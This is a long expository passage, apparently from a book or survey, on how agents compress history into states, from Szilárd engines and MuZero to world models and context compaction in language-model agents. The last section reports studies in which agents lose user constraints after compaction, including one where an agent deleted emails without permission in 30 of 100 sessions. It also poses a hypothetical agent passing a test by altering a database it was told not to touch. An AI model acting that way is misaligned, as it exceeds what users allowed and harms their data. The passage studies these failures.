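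The best records are not deterministic. They assign each reading to a memory state with some probability, and a reading at the exact centre goes to either of two states with equal chance. Daimer and Still (2023), in *The physical observer in a Szilárd engine with uncertainty*, explain why with a stepped divider, for which every reading either settles the matter or reveals nothing. Suppose that 70% of readings are informative and that T′ is twice T. Their formulas give these results, rounded and in units of kT ln 2:

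| What the agent records | Cost | Work extracted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left or right half of the box | 1.00 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| Clearly left, clearly right or uninformative | 1.58 | 1.40 | −0.18 |
| Clearly left, or anything else | 0.93 | 0.99 | +0.05 |
| Left or right, choosing at random if uninformative | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| The same, but with 5% of clear readings recorded wrongly | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |

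The random choice saves 0.30 in work and loses no accuracy. When a reading is uninformative, the machine puts a partition in the middle of the memory box and leaves it there. The memory's particle is equally likely to be on either side, and making this record takes no work because the machine hasn't compressed anything. A deterministic record would be wrong just as often for these readings, but the machine would have to do work to make it.

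Allowing errors in 5% of clear readings further reduces the work needed. To record a clear reading with certainty, the machine must squeeze the memory's particle from the whole box into half of it. If it first inserts the partition 5% of the way in from one end, the particle is usually in the larger part, which needs slightly less squeezing. Occasionally the particle is in the small part, and the machine recovers some work as that part expands but makes the wrong record. At this temperature ratio, the work saved is worth more than the lost accuracy.

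For this engine, the best strategy is to remember nothing when the ratio is below 1.43 and to keep a two-state record with random choices when it is between 1.43 and 2. Above 2, the agent adds a third state that means "do nothing" and assigns every uninformative reading to it. Just above 2, it also assigns about 43% of the clear readings to that state to use less memory, but it is never wrong when it acts. By a ratio of 10, it records almost all clear readings. If more than half the readings are uninformative, a two-state record is never the best choice.

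Daimer and Still compare three classes of observer. The first may use any record, the second only records of the simple random kinds just described, and the third only deterministic ones. The first two do equally well, and the third does worse except at high ratios, where memory takes relatively little energy. A shorter companion letter, *Thermodynamically rational decision making under uncertainty* (Daimer and Still, 2023), considers engines in which between 50% and 90% of readings are informative, at ratios up to 2. In more than 60% of the range where such an engine can produce net work, an observer with deterministic records cannot produce any.

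### The information bottleneck

Dividing the net work by kT turns the agent's problem into choosing the probabilities p(m | x) that minimize

I(M, X) − τ × I(M, U)

where τ is T′/T. Machine learning researchers already had a name for this problem. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 1999 as the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what they reveal about some chosen variable. In machine learning, the designer usually picks the number τ that trades one aim against the other. Still derived the same method from the limit on an engine's work, where the two temperatures fix τ.

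The solution satisfies

p(m | x) ∝ p(m) × exp(−τ D)

where D measures how far the odds implied by the reading x differ from the odds that memory state m stands for. A computer starts with a guess, assigns the readings by this rule, recalculates how often each state occurs and what odds it stands for, and repeats until nothing changes. When τ is small, the assignments are vague. As τ grows they sharpen, and new memory states appear at particular values.

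The rule depends on the reading only through the odds it implies, which are the agent's belief state. It therefore treats two readings the same if they imply the same odds, however far apart they are in the box. Unlike ordinary lumping, the bottleneck also penalizes retained information, which can make it worthwhile to merge readings that imply different odds.

Irrelevant information also lowers the engine's efficiency, the share of the heat it absorbs at T′ that it turns into work. No engine can exceed the Carnot limit, 1 − T/T′. With an upright divider, Szilárd's engine can reach it in principle. Still and Daimer find that a tilted one reaches

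1 − (T/T′) × I(M, X) / I(M, U)

With an uncertain region only 1% of the box wide and a temperature ratio of 2, the best memory gives an efficiency of about 49%, against a Carnot limit of 50%. At an angle of 45° and the same ratio, the engine cannot produce net work. At a ratio of 10, its efficiency is only slightly more than 50%, against a limit of 90%, because its memory holds almost four times as much irrelevant information as relevant. Even at a ratio of 80, it reaches only about 88%, against a limit of 98.75%.

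### Experiments with trapped beads

Real information engines usually hold a microscopic bead in a laser trap. In *Performance limits of information engines* (2024), the trap moves up whenever the bead happens to jump above a set height. The bead gains height although the trap does no work on it. Such experiments typically run at a single temperature, and Daimer and Still warn in their letter that processing information could then take more energy than the engine gains.

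*Extracting work from hidden degrees of freedom* (Muruga, Ginot and colleagues, 2026) describes a different engine that also has to infer something its sensor cannot detect. The researchers trapped a bead in a fluid containing a tangled molecular network, which takes about six seconds to settle after a disturbance. A camera tracked the bead but not the network. To test whether the bead's position was enough to predict its motion, they compared groups of runs that had the same spread of positions but different histories. The groups behaved differently afterwards, most clearly when the earlier reading was about a second old, so position alone lacked the Markov property.

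Muruga and colleagues extracted energy from the network by using two readings, which give more information about it than the bead's position at one moment. They shaped the trap into two wells, waited until the bead had hopped from the left well to the right, and then moved the trap by 360 nanometres. Over 100 runs, the average work extracted exceeded the bead's initial potential energy, so the rest must have come from the disturbed network. This figure doesn't subtract the energy used for measuring and recording.

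### Many steps, limited time and ordinary computers

Still and Daimer's agent makes one decision per cycle and then discards its record, so it never has to update a memory. *Optimal Control of a Mesoscopic Information Engine* (Panizon, 2026) solves a problem with many steps, in which an agent must move a trapped bead to a target by a deadline and spends energy on each measurement of the bead. The best times to measure depend on the variance of the agent's belief and not on the mean, so the agent can work them out in advance, as with the Kalman filter. A measurement that takes more than kT/2 of energy is never worthwhile. Just before the deadline, no measurement is worthwhile, however little energy it takes, because too little time remains to use the result. Panizon counts the energy spent on measurements but not on storing the belief, so this agent has no reason to make its memory less precise.

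The best figures for the tilted engine also assume that every piston moves extremely slowly. Faster movement wastes energy, and Still and Daimer expect a time limit to change which record is best. The figures exclude the energy needed to compute the best record, which the designer has to compute only once.

Ordinary computers are far from these limits. By a rough estimate, the charge that stores one bit in a computer's working memory holds about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, more than a million times kT ln 2 at room temperature. A computer that used such a memory to run Szilárd's engine would use far more energy to store each record than it could extract from the particle. For a robot that moves objects weighing kilograms, however, the energy in one more stored bit is negligible, and the difficulty of planning and learning is a much stronger reason to keep its state small.

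## Learned states: a game-playing program and a robot sorting a pile

The agent in the tilted engine had to decide how precisely to record each reading, but it didn't have to discover that the empty side of the box was what mattered, because Still and Daimer had built that in. A program that learns to play video games from the screen receives only coloured dots and a score, and it isn't told which dots are the ball.

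The simplest approach is to give the program a piece of its history. DeepMind's first Atari agents, published in 2013 and 2015, received the last four frames because it takes at least two to show which way a ball is moving, as with the pole. Later programs used longer windows. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which received the last 32 colour frames, about 885,000 numbers in all. It also received the last 32 actions, because an action in an Atari game doesn't always have a visible effect.

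A chess position lacks the Markov property even when the whole board is visible, because the rules for draws depend on earlier moves. A player can claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, or if the same position has occurred three times. MuZero received the last 100 board positions in chess so that it could predict draws correctly, but only the last eight in Go and shogi.

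A window of frames leaves out anything relevant that happened before it began, and most of what it contains is useless. The program still has to turn the window's 885,000 numbers into something it can plan with.

### MuZero's three functions

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, knew the rules of chess, Go and shogi, and used them to work out which position would follow each move. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules. It consists of three functions, all neural networks:

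1. The representation function h turns the recent observations into an internal state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
2. The dynamics function g takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
3. The prediction function f takes an internal state and estimates how good each action looks and how much reward will follow: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). The first output is called the policy and the second the value.

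Schrittwieser and colleagues call s a hidden state, but s is inside the network, not in the world, so it is an agent state. Later papers usually call it a latent state.

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. It starts from the latent state for the current position and follows actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches an untried action, it applies g to get a new latent state and f to evaluate that state. It repeats this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari games, then tends to choose the actions it explored most.

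For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has already played. It computes s⁰ at the start of the stretch, applies g with the five actions it really took, and compares its predictions with what happened:

loss = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

The target for the reward is the number of points the program scored. The target for the value is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the rewards over the next several steps plus an estimate of later rewards. The target for the policy is the share of the search that each action received. The last term discourages large network weights θ.

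This loss doesn't compare the latent state with the board, so MuZero need not be able to reconstruct the position, and its latent states need not correspond to legal positions. The program checks which moves are legal only for the real position at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned not to suggest moves that never occur. The search can even continue past checkmate, where the network should keep predicting the same result. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the agent as free to make up its own internal rules, as long as they help it plan accurately.

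The loss only partly matches the test for an information state. It includes the condition on rewards, but it doesn't require the latent state that g predicts for the next turn to equal the one that h computes when that turn comes. The two only have to lead to the same rewards, values and policies. (The approximate information states that Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Discrete Approximate Information States in Partially Observable Environments*, study come from training on both conditions.)

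MuZero nevertheless played Go slightly better than AlphaZero. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier program, R2D2, scored 1,921% without planning, and it trained on almost twice as many frames.

### Wrong about the world, right for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a model can ignore so much and still be good for planning. A planner uses a model to carry out Bellman updates. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update is

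Tπv(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where π supplies the action a, and the model supplies the reward and the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

A problem with two states shows how badly such a model can misdescribe the world. A lamp above a button is either red or blue. At each step the agent can press the button for a reward of 1, or walk away with a single payment of 8. The lamp changes colour after 90% of presses. Now take a model in which the lamp never changes colour. It is wrong nine times out of ten, but with γ = 0.9, pressing forever is worth 10 whatever the colour, and the updates agree:

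World: 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10) = 10

Model: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

An agent with either model keeps pressing, which is the best plan. The two models are value equivalent for every policy and for every function that gives both colours the same number.

Suppose instead that pressing earns 2 when the lamp is blue and nothing when it is red. In the world, an agent that sees a red lamp should still press, because the lamp will probably be blue next time, and pressing forever is worth about 9.4. In the model, the lamp stays red and pressing is worth nothing, so the agent takes the 8. The reward now depends on the lamp's colour, so the agent needs a model that predicts the colour correctly.

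Grimm and colleagues prove the general result that fewer models remain value equivalent to the world as the sets of policies and functions grow, and that only the true model is left when the sets include every policy and function. For the lamp, adding one function that gives the colours different numbers is enough.

Value equivalence is most useful when a model is too small to get everything right and a criterion is needed for choosing which errors it makes. In one example, an agent at home can take action a or action b. Each may leave it at home or send it to X or Y, and from X or Y it always returns home on the next step. It earns a reward of 1 whenever a step ends at home. The model has only one adjustable number per action, the probability of going to X, and must divide the remaining probability equally between home and Y.

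| | Home | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a in the world | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Action a, model fitted to the observed moves | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Action a, model fitted to values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Action b, in the world and in both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The best plan is to take action a every time, because a keeps the agent at home most often. The model fitted to the observed moves gets the probability of X exactly right, but it underestimates the chance of staying at home, so planning with it selects b. The model fitted to values gets all three probabilities for a wrong, but planning with it still selects a, because X and Y are equally good for the agent and confusing them does no harm.

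Grimm and colleagues also compared the two kinds of fitting on a maze of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a version of the cart and pole. Models fitted to values generally produced better policies, especially when the models had tightly limited capacity.

### Policies the model has not seen

MuZero learns from games it plays itself, so its training data comes from its own policies. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model can also evaluate other policies. The researchers trained 30 agents on the cart and pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (in which the agent lands a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic, so for any sequence of actions the researchers could compare the total reward the model predicted with the total the game gave.

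When the model evaluated the agent's own current policy, its errors were close to zero over a step or two and grew steadily up to the ten steps used in training (five in Breakout). By this measure, the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data. This doesn't contradict the proof in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), cited by He and colleagues, that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's value errors. The bound guarantees accuracy only if training brings the loss close to zero.

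The researchers then tried every sequence of eight pushes on the cart, 256 in all, and every sequence of four actions in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. Models saved early in training were also inaccurate for the policies that the same agents adopted later, with large errors on the cart and in Lunar Lander. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search using the model will not find a better policy if the model underestimates its value.

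To measure the effect on planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search, so that the search's success depended on the model. They ran the search with and without the learned policy that normally guides it towards promising actions.

| Task | Search without the policy's guidance | Search with the policy's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Partly successful, but far worse than with the true dynamics | Better than the policy alone |
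| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

The policy's guidance saves time and also keeps the search near actions that the agent often takes, where the model is most accurate. This may be why MuZero can plan so well in Go despite its model's weaknesses. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it did as well as a search that used the real rules. In Atari, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, which they attributed to a less accurate model.

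The cause resembles what misled the Q-learner that watched another agent pull the walker. In both cases, what the program learned about an action depended on who had been choosing actions and when. A designer could have used the positions and velocities of the cart and pole as a state that worked for any policy. MuZero's latent state for the cart and pole contains eight numbers, twice as many as mechanics requires, and still doesn't support reliable predictions for unfamiliar pushes. Its loss allows the network to leave out irrelevant detail but doesn't require the state to be small or general.

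He and colleagues studied only MuZero, and they note that their conclusions may not apply to later programs with additional training objectives. They suspect that a richer objective, such as reconstructing the observations, would help a model generalise when data are scarce. An earlier test gives this idea limited support. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that training MuZero to predict observations as well made its model slightly more accurate but did not change its behaviour in any important way.

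### How many particles make a pile

A robot sweeping corn kernels into a pile could in principle track every kernel, of which there may be hundreds. But it would then spend its time predicting collisions between kernels, when it only needs the pile's location.

In *Dynamic-Resolution Model Learning for Object Pile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the robot varies how much detail it uses to describe the pile. A camera above the table records colour and depth, and a program represents the pile by a chosen number of particles, each a point in space. The program picks each new particle as far as possible from those already picked, so even a coarse description is likely to include strays. If one kernel in 500 has rolled away, a random sample of ten would miss it 98% of the time, but this method will usually include it among the first few particles.

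A neural network then predicts how a push will move each particle, taking nearby particles into account, and it works for any number of particles. The robot uses it to compare possible sequences of pushes, carries out the first push of the best one, then looks at the pile again and plans again. The particles have positions but no velocities. Positions are enough for almonds or granola, which stop almost as soon as the pusher does. M&Ms can keep rolling, so their motion is harder to predict from positions alone, but the robot still gathered them, probably helped by looking again after every push.

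The robot has a fixed time to plan, and using more particles allows fewer attempts to improve the plan. To find the best compromise, Wang and colleagues generated many pairs of a starting pile and a goal. For each pair, a program searched for the number of particles that led to the best plan within the time limit, with a penalty for very large numbers. The researchers then trained another network to predict this number from the camera image and the goal.

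The best number of particles depended on the goal and on how far the work had progressed. A coarse description was enough for pushing a pile into a circle, whereas a more complicated target shape required more particles. When the kernels were scattered, the robot only had to find the outlying ones and push them inwards. Once most were inside the circle, it needed a more exact outline of the heap to find the part that still stuck out. In a real trial, the chosen number of particles rose as the pile approached the target.

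Fixed resolutions did worse when the robot gathered corn. With 75 or 100 particles, it was unlikely to find a good plan in the time available. With 25, it ended about as close to the goal as the adaptive robot did, but took longer because that number was a poor choice for the first pushes. In simulated tests of gathering piles and forming shapes, the adaptive method almost always had the highest success rate, whatever the threshold for success. The real robot also pushed carrots and almonds into the letters J, T and U. With help from a program that planned the route, it moved two piles of different objects to separate targets without mixing them.

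The right state for the walker changed when the reward changed, but here the most useful description can change from one push to the next even if the goal stays the same. The time limit also matters, because extra particles would do little harm if planning time were unlimited, just as extra memory would do no harm to an engine that could store it without penalty.

### What should a world model predict?

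MuZero and the pile robot were both trained for a specific task. Many researchers now want to train a "world model", a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, before choosing a task for it. Without a task there are no rewards or values, so something else must determine what information the latent state keeps.

One option is to reconstruct the observations, as the Dreamer programs do. An encoder compresses each frame into a latent state, a second network predicts the next latent state from the history and the action, and a decoder is trained to redraw the frame. The agent then practises on these predictions, so it doesn't need to play the real game at every step. Because the decoder has to redraw the whole frame, the latent state tends to keep whatever is visible.

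The alternative is to predict the next latent state without reconstructing the observation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a design that does this, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder processes what the agent has seen, another processes what it will see, and a predictor estimates the second encoder's output from the first's. If the encoders drop details that nobody could predict, prediction becomes easier. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports LeCun's example of an object about to fall. The direction of the fall and every pixel of the next frame are unpredictable, so training a system to predict such details is training it "to do something that's impossible."

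An encoder can meet this objective perfectly by giving the same output for every input, as *Delta-JEPA* (2026) notes. Researchers call this failure collapse, and it is the same problem as the summary that always equals 7. *CF-JEPA* (2026) lists the main remedies. Some designs take an encoder trained on another task and keep it fixed. Others penalize latent states that vary too little between inputs, or push their distribution towards a bell curve, as *LeWorldModel* (2026) does when it learns both the encoder and the dynamics from scratch.

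Preventing collapse ensures that the latent state contains some information, but not necessarily the information the task requires. For example, an encoder might be able to keep only one number about a simple game in which the agent slides a paddle to catch a small ball. A large screen behind the ball flickers at random, and the border's colour varies between games but never changes during one.

| What the number has to predict | What it would probably represent |
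|---|---|
| The pixels of the present frame | The brightness of the screen, which affects the most pixels |
| Its own next value, without being constant across games | The colour of the border, which is perfectly predictable |
| The action taken between two frames | The position of the paddle |
| Rewards and values | The distance between the paddle and the ball |

Real encoders keep many more numbers, so the choice is less stark, but they tend to favour similar information. Several recent designs add another objective to correct this. *CF-JEPA* trains its network to infer the action from successive latent states, which favours information about things the agent can influence. *LeWAM* (2026) trains its encoder to predict both actions and latent states from recorded behaviour, without rewards or pixel reconstruction. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) observes that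 a designer who removes the decoder must choose something else to anchor the latent state.

### The evidence for each side

Part of the case for reconstruction is how much Dreamer's success depends on it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports tests in which some versions of DreamerV3 were trained without letting rewards and values shape the latent state, and others without letting reconstruction shape it. The program relied mostly on reconstruction. DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons.

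Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to get diamonds from recordings, without playing the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first agent to do so, and that it substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data. The paper also reports that an agent trained simply to imitate the recorded players did better when built on Dreamer 4's latent states than when built on Gemma 3, a Google language model. This is some evidence that a state learned by reconstruction can serve more than one method of learning, although all the tests used the same game.

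Dreamer's results seem to conflict with the finding that reconstruction hardly changed MuZero. The reason may be how much each program learns from other sources. MuZero's search provides detailed policy and value targets at every step, and an agent with fewer such targets probably benefits more from reconstructing the pixels.

Reconstruction also has a measurable drawback. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) explains that when images are corrupted, DreamerV3's objective encourages it to store the corruption. Dropping the decoder only partly solves the problem, because the encoder still receives the corrupted pixels. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares predicting observations with latent prediction on a simulated task in which an agent steers a point across a plane. Noisier observations and longer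 plans both favoured latent prediction. The gap was widest when the goal took 25 steps to reach, because the success rate of the planner that predicted observations had fallen sharply by then. The noise was irrelevant to the task by design, so the test could not penalize a model for discarding too much.

The largest demonstration of latent prediction is *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then used 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes the robot's actions into account. The robot plans by searching for actions whose predicted latent state is close to that of a goal image. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the system could control real robot arms without rewards or task-specific training, and its encoder correctly identified the action in 77.3% of short videos on a standard test of motion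 understanding.

The *V-JEPA 2* paper acknowledges that the robot's abilities depend on what the encoder has captured. Suppose a robot has to leave a jar with its lid screwed tight, but the encoder drops the small difference between a tight lid and a loose one. The goal pictures of the tight lid and the loose lid then have the same latent state, so planning cannot make the robot prefer the tight lid.

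Earlier versions of Dreamer without reconstruction did worse than the original in Crafter, a small survival game, but *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) matched the original's performance by replacing the decoder with a JEPA-style predictor. Many comparisons change both reconstruction and latent prediction at once, so a model that reconstructs its input may do badly because it lacks latent prediction, not because it has a decoder. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) reduced this difference by adding latent prediction to models that reconstruct. Its results did not show that models generally do better with or without reconstruction.

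*VJEPA* (2026) treats the latent state as an information state and shows theoretically that it can support optimal control even if the observation cannot be reconstructed from it. Similarly, the walker's distance from 0 was enough for one reward, although it could not predict the next position. But the argument assumes that the latent state contains enough information to evaluate the outcomes of the available actions. A state that only predicts its own future values may not contain enough, and the colour of the border in the ball game would not.

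### LeCun's argument from levels of description

LeCun also defends latent prediction by comparing it with scientific modelling. A reductionist model calculates what a system will do from the behaviour of its parts. A phenomenological model relates a few large-scale quantities directly, and it may be accurate enough and much faster to compute even if it explains nothing. LeCun wants machines to find abstract descriptions of this kind themselves and use them to make predictions. The machines would also plan at several levels, using coarse long-term predictions to set goals for finer short-term ones.

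The gas law is a good example of what LeCun has in mind. Nobody predicts the pressure in a tank by reconstructing the positions of its atoms. But physicists chose pressure, temperature and volume for particular measurements and uses, and the two kinds of argon show that these quantities may not be enough for other uses. Their current values predict their later values very well, so if a system were trained only on latent prediction, nothing in its training would lead it to record which kind of argon is in the tank. Someone who later acquired a whifnium piston would find the state inadequate because it lacks that information.

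Reconstruction would not have helped here either, because the two kinds of argon look the same and a decoder can preserve only what the sensors record. It offers more protection when a new task depends on something visible, such as the lid of the jar. It may be easier to store the original recordings and train a new encoder on them when the task changes. A designer can't recover what the old encoder dropped from the latent states alone.

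## Language-model agents: notes that stand in for the history

A language-model agent keeps its working memory as readable text, whereas MuZero and Dreamer keep their latent states as lists of numbers that people can't interpret. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A program turns the model into an agent by carrying out the commands it writes and adding the results to the text. To repair software, the agent might search the files, edit one, run the tests, read the errors, and continue this way for hours.

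The task is a POMDP. The hidden state is the condition of the machine the agent works on, plus whatever the user wants but hasn't said. The actions are commands and messages, and the observations are the outputs and the user's replies. The agent state is the text in the context window (the text the model can process at once). The agent carries nothing else from one step to the next, because the model's weights don't change during the task.

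The hidden state can include more than the files being edited. In one test from *Returning to Development States* (2026), an agent's progress depended partly on a database that the record of code changes didn't cover. Restoring the whole machine, including the database, nearly halved the computation the next agent needed to finish the job.

### A context window that fills up

At first the text is the agent's full history, which is always an information state. *PABU* (2026) notes that standard agents act on this growing history because nobody knows the ideal summary or the dynamics needed to derive it.

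The record cannot grow forever, because even the larger context windows hold only about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The amount of computation becomes a problem much earlier. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the model processes the whole record each time, then after 400 steps the record is 400,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 80 million in total. Models also tend to use information less well when it is in a very long text.

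The program around the model therefore shortens the text from time to time, which engineers call compaction. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the update as a rule. If z is the present context, a the latest action and o the latest observation, then

next z = z + (a, o), if this fits the budget

next z = C(z + (a, o)), if it does not

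where C is the compressor. Some compressors delete the oldest messages. Others clear old command outputs but keep the commands, and many ask the model to write a summary. In each case the result is a new agent state, which the agent can update without the original history, as Mahajan required. But the next compaction also starts from the shortened text, so a detail that C drops once is gone unless the agent can find it somewhere else.

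Compaction happens often in long sessions. Of the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) examined, 9.7% had at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites a record of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the median compaction removed 73% of the context.

### Notes for a repair

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that bills subscribers. The test for renewals on 29 February fails, and the agent thinks that any of four functions, A to D, is equally likely to be at fault. It has changed A and then B without success and reversed both changes. The user has told it not to alter the customer database without asking. When the context fills up, the agent replaces it with these notes:

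- The renewal test for 29 February fails.
- Changing A or B does not help. C and D are untried.
- Do not alter the customer database without asking.

To apply the two information-state conditions, suppose a repair is worth 10 to the user, each attempt is worth −1, and an unauthorised change to the database is worth −100. From either the notes or the full history, the agent can calculate that trying C is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average and that trying A again is worth −1. It can also predict its next notes from the current ones. After it tries C, either the program works or only D is left. Neither the old error messages nor the order in which it tried A and B affects these calculations, so the notes can omit both.

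If the notes omit the failed fixes, all four functions look equally promising and each attempt seems to be worth 1.5. The condition on rewards then fails, and the agent needs 2.5 attempts on average instead of 1.5. The note "try C next" would be enough for one step but would fail the condition on transitions, because if C didn't work, the agent couldn't tell which functions were left.

Losing the user's instruction is worse. Suppose the agent could also make the test pass by changing the renewal dates in the database. Without the instruction, this seems to be worth 10 − 1 = 9, but its true value is −91.

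The agent can recover some of this information more easily than the rest. It can find the failing test by rerunning all the tests, and it can reread a file to get its contents. Leaving these out breaks the conditions only slightly, by the command or two needed to recover them. Rediscovering that A and B don't help takes two attempts. But no command will reveal the user's instruction if it exists only in the conversation.

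Now suppose the user asks for an account of who changed what. In one session the agent changed A and B itself. In another, the user changed B by hand and then reversed the change. Both sessions lead to the same files and notes, and the best way to continue the repair is the same in both. But the correct accounts differ, so the condition on rewards fails for the new task. Rereading the files won't help, because they hold no trace of either change. Version-control software records the author of each committed change, but not of an edit reversed before committing. The agent needed to keep a list of edits with their authors from the start. If it had only needed to give the account, it could have left out that C and D were untried.

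Designers have to guess at such needs in advance. A summarising prompt in *ChainSWE* (2026) instructs the model to record, among other things, the task, the relevant files, the edits already made and the next steps, and to discard "chatter". But a remark discarded as chatter during a repair may be evidence the model needs later to explain that repair.

### What shorter memories save

In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) trained agents to write down their beliefs. At each step, the agent rewrites its belief in ordinary language, using only the old belief and the latest action and observation. It then chooses an action based on the new belief alone. In one task, the agent questioned a simulated user about a vaguely described Python function and then wrote the function, which had to pass ten hidden tests.

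Rewarding only the final result gave the agent little guidance about what to write down. Lidayan and colleagues therefore added a reward for beliefs from which the model could reconstruct the latest observation. The added reward roughly halved the gap between the agent's test scores and those of an agent with the full history.

Satish and colleagues compared compressors in nearly 35,000 runs on two sets of programming tasks, without training the models. The table includes their results for one model, Qwen3.5-35B, on repairing real software.

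| Agent | What replaces the full record | Tokens, relative to the full record | Success with the full record | Success with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidayan and colleagues | Written beliefs | 30% | 39.3% | 31.4% |
| Lidayan and colleagues | Written beliefs, with the extra reward | 43% | 39.3% | 35.6% |
| Satish and colleagues | The record without old command outputs | 57% | 53.0% | 53.7% |
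| Satish and colleagues | A summary of everything so far | 59% | 53.0% | 42.0% |

The first two rows compare the longest text the model handled in an attempt, and the last two compare the total it processed.

Clearing old outputs is much cruder than summarising, but it did better here. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) had found that hiding old outputs halved the cost and matched the success rate of summaries. These outputs are often file contents that the agent can read again. On the second set of tasks, with more varied work at a command line, 11 of the 12 compressors lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. Satish and colleagues suspect that those tasks depend more on intermediate results that the files don't preserve.

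Similar success rates can also come from solving different tasks. One combination of clearing and summarising solved 52 of 100 repairs, against 53 with the full record, but the 52 included seven that failed with the full record and left out eight that succeeded with it.

Written beliefs can preserve almost all the information an agent needs when the designer knows what they should contain. In a game where the agent had to guess a three-digit code, Lidayan and colleagues rewarded beliefs that correctly listed the digits still possible in each position. The agent then needed slightly fewer guesses than one with the full history and used 60% less memory. The list is not quite a sufficient statistic, however. If the agent learns that the code contains a 3 but not in the first position, the list can rule out a 3 there but cannot express that one of the other two positions must hold a 3.

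Models without this training made mistakes that persisted. In one such game, a model wrongly assumed that a code could not repeat a digit and carried the error from each belief to the next. An agent with the full history could have checked the assumption against the earlier feedback.

### Losses that the files cannot make good

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks that ran for hours. Compacting the context early or late made little difference to those two models' scores. In one task, an agent had to recreate an existing program without copying it, using the internet, or building its version around the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing.

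The two findings are compatible because the score was the share of tests that the new program passed, and breaking a rule didn't lower it. A summary without the rules could therefore work almost perfectly for that score. For someone who also cared about the rules, the same summary would fail the condition on rewards. In records of real sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

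In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a message asked it to continue but did not give permission, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Across a wider set of tests, summaries and other compressors kept only 17% of such constraints on average. A separate program that copied constraints out of the conversation and attached them to the summary kept over 90%.

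A summary can also lose a decision the agent has already made. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied an agent that had chosen how to fix a copying problem in a terminal program but hadn't yet written the code. They restarted it many times from that moment. Without compaction, it carried out its plan in all 15 runs. After an ordinary summary, it did so in only 13 of 35, although nothing prevented it from working the plan out again. The agent had stated the decision only in its private reasoning, which the summariser did not receive, and 26 of the 35 summaries described the approach as impossible. Woolford and Suzuki also designed a compressor that kept the agent's visible messages word for word and let the agent search the old record. With this compressor, the agent carried out the plan in 24 of 35 runs. They tested a single decision in a single session, so the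 exact rates may not carry over to other tasks.

An agent can also lose track of its progress. Min and colleagues used simulated phone apps in which the agent could look up earlier information again. In tests with very short contexts, they sampled the agent's next action at points where a run had been about to end. The agent stopped in 45% of samples with a summary, 77% with only the most recent messages, and 67% with the full history. The summary might have contained the right facts without making it clear whether the task was finished.

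### Belief states inside the network

The text limits what the model can know about the task, but the model still has to extract useful information from the text. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether the activations of small transformers contain a belief state. Transformers are the kind of network behind current language models.

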